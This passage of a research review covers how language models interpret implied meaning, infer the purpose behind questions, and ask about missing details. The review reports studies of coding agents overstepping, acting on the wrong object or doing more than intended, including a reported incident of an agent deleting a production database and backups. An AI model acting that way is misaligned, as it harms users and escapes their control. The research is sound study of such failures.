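Yu and colleagues got a different result for preference tuning when they asked models to explain remarks in their own words. In one item, a colleague leaving work on a Friday asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the reply is either "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain what the speaker means by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then compared explanations from different training stages of the same model.

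For OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, the supervised version beat the base version in 73% of comparisons, and the preference-tuned version beat the supervised one in 80%. Preference tuning won in every family tested. Supervised tuning won in every case except the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose base version beat the supervised version 57% to 43%.

Preference tuning made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 much better at explaining remarks but no better at choosing between yes and no. It may have improved a finer kind of understanding that a yes-or-no question misses, or it may have taught the model to write explanations that a judge likes, which is close to what preference tuning is for. Two human annotators largely agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on a sample (kappa between 0.56 and 0.73), so the wins don't come from a quirk of that model. But people can also prefer a better-written explanation,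 so their agreement doesn't settle which reason is right.

### Training for implied meaning directly

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on implied meaning itself. They took existing collections of indirect answers, had GPT-4o mini write a short explanation of why each answer meant yes or no, and trained the models to produce the explanation before the label. This made the models about 11 points more accurate than training on labels alone did. The best, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, did about as well as an untuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

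Those gains came on the kind of question the models had trained on and two related kinds. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The model's score on Ruis and colleagues' test rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its score on Hu and colleagues' quiz, which includes jokes, irony and indirect requests, fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. Park and colleagues note that the training data included an expanded version of Ruis and colleagues' test.

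Their own method avoids such data. The model writes short stories and questions about what a speaker meant, then discards the half it rates lowest. It answers the remaining questions with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. For example, if Juan had been free on Friday, he would probably have said yes instead of mentioning work. The model then trains on its successful answers with the instructions removed, so that it learns to make the comparison without being told to. In the last stage, it gets a reward whenever a copy of the original model judges its answer correct. At the strictness Park and colleagues used for choosing training answers, this judge agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 examples.

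With this training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 82.7% to 86.5% on Ruis and colleagues' test in one run, and averaged 85.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That is about level with the average human annotator, who scored 86.2%, though the best annotator reached 92%. The model also came within a point of people on Hu and colleagues' quiz, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge didn't get worse.

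The comparison of alternatives may matter less than the training as a whole. When Park and colleagues ran the same procedure with a general instruction to consider what the speaker meant, the model scored 84.3%, two points below the full method. That difference is about as large as the sampling error on 600 items, although the full method also did better on the other tests. They also sorted the model's mistakes on Hu and colleagues' quiz. Mistakes from reading too literally fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions fell from 40 to 22, but the training did not reduce inferences that the story didn't support.

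Some models have improved so much since 2022 that they have little room left to gain on this test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 already scored about as well as GPT-4 before Park and colleagues trained it. Not all newer models start that high. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS, scored 74.3% at its low reasoning setting, only a little above text-davinci-001, and rose to 80.7% with the extra training.

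### When a model reasons for longer

Many recent models let the user switch long reasoning on or off, so researchers can test its effect without changing anything else in the model. Kou and colleagues tested this in 40 open models and seven commercial ones. On the implied answers from Ruis and colleagues' test, reasoning usually helped or made no clear difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 6.5 points and GPT-5 about 6, but both gains could be due to chance. On a larger collection of indirect answers, the same Qwen3 model gained 17.5 points. A few models gained more than 20 points on Ruis and colleagues' items, but they had no setting for turning reasoning off. Kou and colleagues had to insert an empty reasoning section, which these models had not been trained with, so their scores without reasoning may be artificially low.

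Reasoning had the opposite effect on "some" and "or". Kou and colleagues gave models a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered yes 28 points less often and the 32-billion-parameter version 51 points less often. GPT-5 answered yes about 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Of the 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or", or both.

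To see where the change happened, Kou and colleagues cut off the Qwen3 model's reasoning at different points and made it answer at once. With no reasoning, it took "some" to mean "not all" in 36% of cases. The share rose to 52% after 128 tokens and fell to 1% by the end of the reasoning. The reasoning often starts from the everyday meaning and then moves to the strict one, in which "some" is compatible with "all".

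That isn't exactly a mistake, because both readings are possible and the sentences have no context to decide between them. But a user who reports that "some of the tests failed" almost certainly means that not all of them did. The effect also isn't universal. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4 took "some" as "not all" more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too when the answer was yes or no, but it did so slightly less often when it had three options.

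Studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, found a similar shift. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reproduces scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at several levels of effort. At low effort, the model got 62.5% of questions right when a character's belief was false and 65.5% when it was true. At high effort, it got 99.5% right when the belief was false and 28.5% when it was true. Its average stayed at 64% because it now answered most questions as if the character's belief were false. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that more effort makes no significant difference on two simpler theory-of-mind tests and lowers performance only on complex ones.

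### Recent models on less tidy material

Model size still matters when a test varies the situation around a remark. On *DRInQ* (2026), one such test, GPT-5-nano got 41% right, GPT-5-mini 71% and the older but larger GPT-4o 82%. Prompts that guided the models through the inference, for example by having them weigh the contextual evidence before choosing a meaning, raised GPT-5-nano to 73% and GPT-5-mini to 81%. They did little for larger models, and no model reached the average human score.

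The gap between people and models is widest in real conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 short written exchanges and 50 remarks from recorded telephone conversations. On the written exchanges, people recognised 91% of the implied meanings and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recognised 81%. On the telephone remarks, people recognised 78% and the best model, the open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, recognised 60%, while the other leading models scored below chance.

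Models matched people on a set of sentences with "some", but two of the models also scored 100% when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the sentences and had them judge only the conclusions. A conclusion such as "Not all places nail them for tax" is plausible by itself, so a model can endorse it without interpreting the original sentence.

The gap on telephone remarks is probably smaller than the scores indicate, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measured people and models differently. People rated how likely each conclusion was on a seven-point scale, and a conclusion counted as recognised if its ratings were above the participants' own averages. Half the items each person rated included a second remark that undercut the conclusion, which lowered those averages and made them easier to exceed. Models had to choose between "True" and "False". In one item, a speaker says "We're close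 to the golf course", implying that they golf near home. That conclusion is likely but far from certain, so a model may have detected the hint and still answered "False".

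## Can models tell what a question or task is for?

In an experiment by the psychologist Herbert Clark, a customer asked liquor store staff, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Staff tended to tell her the price if she had first said that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and to answer yes or no if she had first said that she had $5 to spend. The question was the same both times, so understanding its words wasn't enough to answer it well. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* cites the experiment as evidence that people fit their answers to the asker's broader goal.

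Researchers have tested whether models can identify the purpose of a question or task, using shop questions, why-questions, a puzzle game and a simulated town. Models often succeed when there are few possible purposes and the prompt demonstrates what to look for. With plainer prompts, they tend to list everything or carry out the literal request.

### Offering iced coffee

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) describes a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" answers the question, but a helpful barista adds that there is iced coffee. This answer is over-informative, meaning it gives more than the question asked for. The barista would not normally mention the wine, because someone who wants iced tea probably doesn't want wine.

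When 158 people typed their own answers to questions like this, they most often offered only the best substitute. A second experiment kept the same options but changed the situation so that a different one became the best, and people changed their suggestions accordingly. In an invented example, a guest who asks for a blanket might be glad of a sweater on a cold evening but would rather have a beach towel for sitting on the grass.

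Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same questions to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, sometimes with one solved example in the prompt. These are some of the results from the second experiment:

| | Only the best substitute | Every option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3, example with reasoning but no answer | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3, example with an answer | 54% | 0% |
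| GPT-3, example with reasoning and an answer | 45% | 9% |

Without an example answer, GPT-3 mostly listed all the items instead of working out which one would serve the purpose. A complete list always includes the right item, and writing it takes a model no effort, while the people had to type every word because the experiment blocked copying and pasting. After seeing one example answer, GPT-3 stopped listing and offered the best substitute more often than people did. Explaining the reasoning without giving the answer helped much less, so the example may mainly have shown GPT-3 that it should name one item.

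It is less certain that GPT-3 chose the best substitute by working out the purpose. To give the models the best chance, the researchers always listed the best substitute first, but they showed people the options in random order. A model that simply picked the first option would have looked as if it understood the situation.

### Working backwards from the question

Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, turned the barista's reasoning into a probabilistic model (a polar question is a yes-or-no question). Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, explain how it works. The barista imagines a customer who expects only a yes or a no, and who therefore picks the question whose answer would help her most. The barista then reasons backwards from the question to the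 goal:

P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barista initially thinks a customer is equally likely to want a cold soft drink or a glass of wine. Customers who want a soft drink ask about iced tea 30% of the time, and those who want wine ask about it 1% of the time. After hearing the question, the barista should think the customer wants a soft drink with probability 0.30 / 0.31, or about 97%. If iced coffee is worth 80 points to a customer who wants a soft drink and 5 to one who wants wine, its expected value is about 78. If Chardonnay is worth 5 and 100 points to the same customers, its expected value is about 8. The full model also counts how much the customer learns from an answer about what is available, and subtracts a penalty for saying it.

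People seem to reason at least roughly like this. When 50 participants explained why a reply such as the iced-coffee one was reasonable, 43% of their explanations referred to the asker's goals or wishes, and another 20% to features that mattered for the goal. In 21%, they said only that the two items were similar.

Language models have much of the knowledge that this reasoning needs. GPT-4o mini rated how happy a person who wanted one thing would be to get another, and its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of 453 people. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, reached 0.93. Yet when Qwen2.5 answered the customers directly, it listed every option much more often than people did. In the café experiment, 52% of people's answers offered only the best substitute and 10% listed everything. Without an example in the prompt, all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested matched this pattern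 less closely than an even spread over the five types of answer would have. So a model may rate iced coffee as a good substitute for iced tea and still not use this to decide what to say. Whether the newest chat models do the same is unknown, since the study used models from 2024.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked 35 people to name three goals that each asker might have. Their suggestions were more varied than GPT-4o mini's, which stayed closer to getting the requested item. People were more likely to suggest social reasons, such as getting something for a friend. The probabilistic model could not represent such goals because it had only four possible goals for each scene, one for the requested item and one for each available option.

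### What a why-question is asking

When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton answered that the money was there. This explained why he chose banks over other places, but the asker wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested whether models can tell which alternative an asker has in mind. In one of its stories, Sally opens a window in a hot room. "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, or why she, and not Frank, did something.

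On 15 short stories, each with three possible readings of the question, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people's most common choice 12 times, GPT-5.2 10 times, Mistral 7B 6 times and Qwen2.5 7B 5 times. Guessing would give about 5. With so few stories, the order of the top two means little.

The study also had separate groups of people judge what they had expected to happen, which alternative was closest to what did happen, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted which reading people chose, accounting for 67% of the variation. The models' own judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 3% in Qwen2.5's. GPT-5.2 may therefore reach people's answer in a different way, which may not work for other stories.

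### Fetching the right key

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests whether a model can both identify the purpose of a request and act on it. The model plays a grid game as the partner of a simulated person who wants to reach a gem behind locked doors. In one round, the person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem they seem to be heading for is behind the red door and then a yellow one, so a good partner brings both keys. Bringing only the red key would fulfill the literal request but leave the person stuck at the yellow door.

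Saad and colleagues wrote 20 such rounds, eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. They gave the rounds to three models and to 52 students with science or engineering backgrounds, who each played ten. An answer counted as correct if it matched the person's actual goal.

| | Same instructions as the students | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
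| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

The claim that models matched people rests on the right-hand column. The models in that column had seven examples with the reasoning written out, and rules telling them to infer which gem the person wanted from the person's movements, the grid and the instruction, while the students had two solved rounds to learn from. Under nearly the same conditions as the students, except that the students watched animations and the models read the grid as text, GPT-4o was 30 points behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 20 points behind, a difference just short of statistical significance. The right-hand column therefore shows that GPT-4o can find this kind of goal when it is given rules and worked examples, which an ordinary user doesn't supply with a request.

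The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 85% is 17 rounds out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. The researchers chose the number of examples after trial runs, and if those runs used the same 20 rounds, the 85% would be somewhat too high.

Most of the mistakes came from taking the request too literally. When asked "Can you unlock this red door?" while a blue door also stood in the way, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without the worked examples took unlocking the red door to be the whole task. People made such mistakes too. In the hardest round, where one of two red keys was behind a locked door, only 56% of the students understood the goal, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the examples both got it right.

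The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear. With the students' instructions, GPT-4o labelled all 20 unclear, including the eight clear ones. With the worked examples, it mislabelled five of the clear ones. Even when it labelled every instruction unclear, GPT-4o identified the hidden purpose only half the time.

### "Where is Lin Wei?"

Someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent picks up on this in a simulated town with five characters. The agent can see where the characters are and what they are doing, but it has to call a tool to learn their availability, mood, private wants or beliefs about each other.

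AURA is an agent that estimates the user's unstated need before it looks anything up. It scores the gap between the literal question and the probable need from 0 to 1, and a higher score allows more lookups. If a user asks "Where is Lin Wei?" while she is in the café, AURA might estimate that the user wants to know whether she is free to chat and score the gap 0.6, which allows three lookups. In the worked example, it stops after two because it has learned that she is busy.

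An LLM judge scored how well answers to 100 questions covered the user's hidden need. AURA scored 0.804, an agent with the same tools but no estimate of the need scored 0.733, and an agent that answered literally scored 0.223. Most of the gap between AURA and the literal agent comes from the tools, while estimating the need added 0.071. The literal agent had no tools, so it couldn't have found out that Lin Wei was busy even if it had guessed why the user was asking.

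AURA's gain over the plain agent was largest, at 0.29, for questions that hid a need about availability. It was small for mood and absent for questions about what one character believes about another. The closest test of whether a model can tell what a question is for came from questions that hid a further goal of the user, and on these AURA did worse than the plain agent by 0.09.

Even the gain on availability may not require much insight into purpose. AURA scored slightly higher, at 0.827, when Li and colleagues removed its suggestions of what to look up but kept the limit on lookups. When they replaced the language model's estimate with fixed rules, the score on 25 of the questions fell from 0.803 to 0.368. The model's judgement therefore matters for deciding whether to look beyond the literal question, and much less for deciding what to look for. An agent with unrestricted access to the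 hidden facts scored 0.851 on the same questions, but 25 is too few to show that it was better.

The marking favours longer answers, because it rewards covering the need and doesn't penalise anything else in the answer. Eight people compared AURA's answers with the plain agent's and rated AURA's significantly lower for factual accuracy and no better on the other three qualities. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long. In the main test, GPT-4o mini was both the agent and the marker. The gain reappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model as the agent, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from the marker favouring its own style.

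Li and colleagues wrote the questions and decided what each one left unsaid. They also used "Where is X?" in a separate set of factual questions, where the right answer was the location. A user who only wants to return Lin Wei's umbrella might not care about her mood. Neither set tests whether an agent can tell this user from one who wants to chat, because the same kind of answer is always right within each set.

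### Short lists and open worlds

What a score means depends heavily on how many purposes the test allows. Besch and Gerstenberg's stories each offer three interpretations, so a reader who guesses will be right a third of the time. In the key game, the agent knows from the start that its partner wants a gem and only has to work out which one and how to reach it. In the simulated town, the hidden needs fall into five kinds, and tools are available for looking up the relevant facts.

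Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, test models on problems from automated planning, such as stacking blocks or scheduling satellites. A person wants several things to be true at the end but has told the agent only some of them. The model sees the plan the person expects the agent to follow, which rests on a mistaken picture of the starting situation, and has to name every goal without a list of possible goals to choose from. The person might want any combination of the facts that the plan would bring about, so ten such facts would allow more than a thousand combinations.

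Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters did best. Depending on the type of problem, it found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, but it named exactly the right set in only 12% to 52% of problems. On the satellite problems, it found over half of the hidden goals and named exactly the right set 12% of the time.

It is unclear from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from the longer list of possibilities, because the marking is stricter than in the other tests and there is no human baseline. The goals were also partly random, so common sense about what people want is little help. A person who asks for rent to be paid probably also wants to avoid an overdraft, but nobody has an obvious reason to want block 3 on top of block 4. None of these studies varied only the number of possible purposes, which would measure its effect directly.

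Unlike open requests to an assistant, all these tests also use invented askers, and the researchers or a majority of readers decided what those askers wanted. Guessing why a real user sent a message, as recorded in private notes like those Jin and colleagues collected, is a separate problem.

A real barista who can't tell why a customer wants iced tea can ask. In their first experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to name the person's goals. The prompts didn't mention asking questions, and none of the models asked one.

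## Do models notice missing details and ask about them?

An agent that gets an incomplete instruction can ask the user about the gap, notice it and guess, or carry on without noticing. An observer often can't tell the last two apart, because in both cases the agent acts on something the user never said. When researchers removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, success often fell by 40 points or more. How often agents asked ranged from never to almost always, depending on the model, the software that runs it and what was missing. Answers from simulated users usually recovered only part of the loss. In the one direct comparison with people, people did better than the typical model, apparently because they held more useful conversations.

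### When a question is worth asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the example "Send the report to the team." Suppose the user belongs to two teams. A wrong guess costs 20 minutes of apologising and resending, and a question costs one minute. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, guessing costs (1 − p) × 20 minutes on average, so the agent should ask whenever

cost of a question < (1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess

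At 70% confidence, guessing wastes an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 97%, it wastes 0.6 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is 95% confidence.

The rule assumes that the answer resolves the ambiguity. If only half of the answers did, asking would bring half the benefit and the break-even point would drop to 90%. The agent's confidence also has to be accurate. An agent that hasn't noticed the second team is in effect certain of its guess, so under the rule it would never ask, however serious the mistake.

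Some mistakes are very damaging. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a production database and its backups while working on a test environment at a company called PocketOS. If a mistake takes a working week to fix and a question still takes a minute to answer, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure it is right.

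Pu and colleagues point out that questions, besides taking time to answer, interrupt the user, hold up the work until the answer comes, and reduce trust if there are too many. They measured the benefits of questions but left measuring these drawbacks to later work. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the burden of questions by giving its simulated user limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little patience remains for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

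### How much a missing detail costs

Pu and colleagues started from tasks with complete instructions. A language model split each instruction into pieces of information and rated each piece on how badly the task would fail without it and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each instruction and ran agents on the result. They discarded versions that had become a different but complete task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". This left 285 incomplete tasks. In one condition, the agents had a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knew the original instruction. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement.

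The table shows some of the results on two of the three task collections. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks using many tools** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
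| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| **Software issues** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The size of the drop partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. In the first collection, they kept only tasks that three leading models could do, which is why two of the models start at 100%. They also deliberately chose the incomplete versions so that half were ones agents had always failed in earlier trials. The drop therefore isn't an estimate of how much people lose by leaving out details in ordinary use.

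On the first collection, GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run and recovered 32 of the 58 points it had lost. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in fewer runs, with fewer questions in each, and recovered 31 of 53. On software issues, where the agent has to repair a real program, only GPT-5.2 asked often or gained much from asking. (Its final score is slightly above its starting score, but the two cover somewhat different sets of tasks.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly asked and still solved 79% of the incomplete issues, more than any other model solved without answers. It may have found some of the missing details in the code.

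Asking questions helped least on the third collection, office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, but its score rose only from 34% to 40%, compared with 62% on complete instructions. This collection has only 13 original tasks, so its results are less certain.

An LLM judge found needless questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault it found was putting several questions into one message. This may not be a fault, since one interruption that settles two details is less disruptive than two interruptions.

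Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told the user was sitting in the session waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 26 points. When told the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and its average progress rose by 17 points. It also asked less often about details it could do without. The model can therefore adjust its questions sensibly when told how disruptive they would be.

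*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) changes both the agent's instructions and its environment. In one example, the instruction to return a Nike shirt bought on January 15 becomes "return the shirt I bought last week", and the order history contains several shirts from that week. In other tasks, the size the user wants is out of stock, so the task is impossible as stated, or the price has risen, so the agent needs the user's approval. The simulated user answers from a fixed list of facts and tells the agent to decide for itself about anything else.

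Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% when it had to get the user's hidden knowledge by talking to the user, and 78.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it that knowledge. This 36-point difference covers tasks involving impossible goals and approvals as well as missing details. Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 35.7% of the tasks that combined two or three of these problems.

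### Acting on the wrong thing

Acting on the wrong target is often more harmful than failing to act. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 tasks in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. They kept the files and tools the same but wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. The vaguest versions used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several targets.

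A program compared the system before and after each run. An action counted as safe if the agent did only what the user intended, and as overstepping if the agent touched the wrong object or did more than necessary. Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

| Harness and model | Safe action | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
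| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

These are shares of all runs, but the paper's headline figure is that 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed a boundary.

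DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe actions and oversteps because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only finished tasks.

When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were safe. With the vaguest instructions, 9% were safe, and in three-quarters of actions the agent touched the wrong object. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they found in the files. They did better when the instruction was vague about the action but they could still identify the target.

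The agents largely ignored how bad a mistake would be, acting in 65.5% of runs when the system was contained and in 64.0% when it was shared. Under the ask-or-guess rule, an agent should ask far more often when a mistake would be much worse. Claude Code with Haiku, which asked more than any other agent, raised its rate of asking only from 42% to 47%. Unlike Pu and colleagues, Ji and colleagues left the agents to infer how bad a mistake would be from clues in the instruction, which may explain why the agents reacted so little.

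Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the intended action did. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30%, 34% and then 63% of runs as the intended action became less clear, but in only 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a vague intention does not.

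The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after only planning or describing the action. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but they didn't test this. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the experiment can't show how many of the unfinished tasks the agents would have completed with an answer.

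### Missing goals, missing context and missing limits

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. They adapted 48 tasks, such as counting lines in a file, writing sales reports and repairing software, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and each of the other six made the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent may do either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs.

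In the line-counting task, the complete instruction tells the agent to submit the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version without a goal gives only the file's location. Under every version, a run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the limits set by the complete instruction.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Asked | Did both, estimated with answers |
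|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

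The agents got no replies to their questions here either, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. About 95% of those runs had failed, and the same agents would have succeeded on about 80% of the failed runs with the complete instruction. Replies would therefore have raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points (0.318 × 0.95 × 0.80).

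This assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then performs as if it had known from the start. Pu and colleagues' agents received answers, but GPT-5.2 recovered only 32 of 58 points even though it asked in 97% of runs. The estimates in the last column are therefore probably too high.

Agents were more than twice as likely to ask when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. They were also less likely to finish, partly because some had stopped to ask. With estimated answers to their questions included, the missing goal becomes the easier of the two conditions. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when they compared ways of removing information. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to see, so a slightly vague instruction may be more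 dangerous than one with an obvious gap.

Agents seldom asked about limits, but the 0% in the last row is partly due to how Huang and colleagues wrote the tasks. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation, and the complete instruction forbids opening certain protected records. The version without limits drops this ban and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The agent has a tool described as fetching the validation packet for the task, and it fails if it uses that tool. A careful person might well have used it too. Nothing in the instruction suggests that a limit is missing, so an agent has little reason to ask. The version with ambiguous limits tests noticing more fairly because it still forbids clearly secret material, and agents asked in only 6% of those runs.

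An agent's failure to finish a task doesn't mean that it noticed a missing detail. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness and found 112 runs with a missing goal in which the agent kept to the limits but didn't finish. It asked for information in 55 of those runs and not in the other 57.

Doing well on complete instructions didn't predict doing well on incomplete ones. OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models did best on the complete versions but had the two lowest averages of the five models on the incomplete ones. How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, but without NullClaw it varied more between models. Agents in NullClaw asked in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses.

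### Finding a gap when told to look

An agent may miss a gap because it is busy with a task. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ruled out this explanation by asking models only to look for gaps. It uses 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one known gap that would stop a programmer from building the method as intended. For example, one description calls for a comparison model with a matching number of parameters but doesn't make clear what that number is. In 163 of the descriptions, people had found the gap when trying to reproduce published research. Ma and colleagues created the other gaps by changing one detail in a complete description.

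The 13 models Ma and colleagues tested were much better at asking about a known gap than at finding one. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 9.6% of the real gaps. When shown the gap, it produced a suitable question, or a suitable instruction for where to look, 80.6% of the time. Supplying the missing information raised the share of descriptions judged ready to implement from 14% to 98%.

The 9.6% may somewhat understate how well the models find gaps. Each model could name only one gap, and a long description of a method may have a second gap that the researchers didn't count, although they checked for this. They also report no score for people on the same task, so it is unclear how many of the gaps an expert would find by reading alone. Many were found only when somebody tried to build the method.

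Models did poorly even on the easier question of whether a description was complete. Ma and colleagues averaged two F1 scores, one for complete descriptions and one for incomplete ones. With equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50 and always giving the same answer would score about 33. On the real gaps, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 67.5, and ten of the 13 models scored below 50.

### Asking well, and a comparison with people

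An agent that knows it lacks information still has to ask about the right things. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents planned trips for a simulated user who at first gave only basic details. The user revealed each preference as a hint, for example by mentioning a packed schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences by asking (26%), and GPT-4o uncovered 24%. Depending on the model, only about a tenth to a third of the messages to the user touched on one of the user's preferences.

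GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when it had to choose one option for each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel. Its score rose to 0.71 when it could name several options and only the best one counted, even though it had uncovered just 13% of the preferences by asking. Because extra options didn't lower its score, it could do well by listing many of them instead of finding out what the user wanted, much as GPT-3 listed every drink in the café experiment.

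Dai, He and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. A POMDP is a mathematical description of decisions made without seeing the whole situation. A simulated user has a specific product, office task or programming task in mind but begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a toy excavator. The assistant talks to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when it knows enough to start. After each turn, the model also ranks 15 candidates outside the conversation, so the researchers can check whether it has identified the right one. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time.

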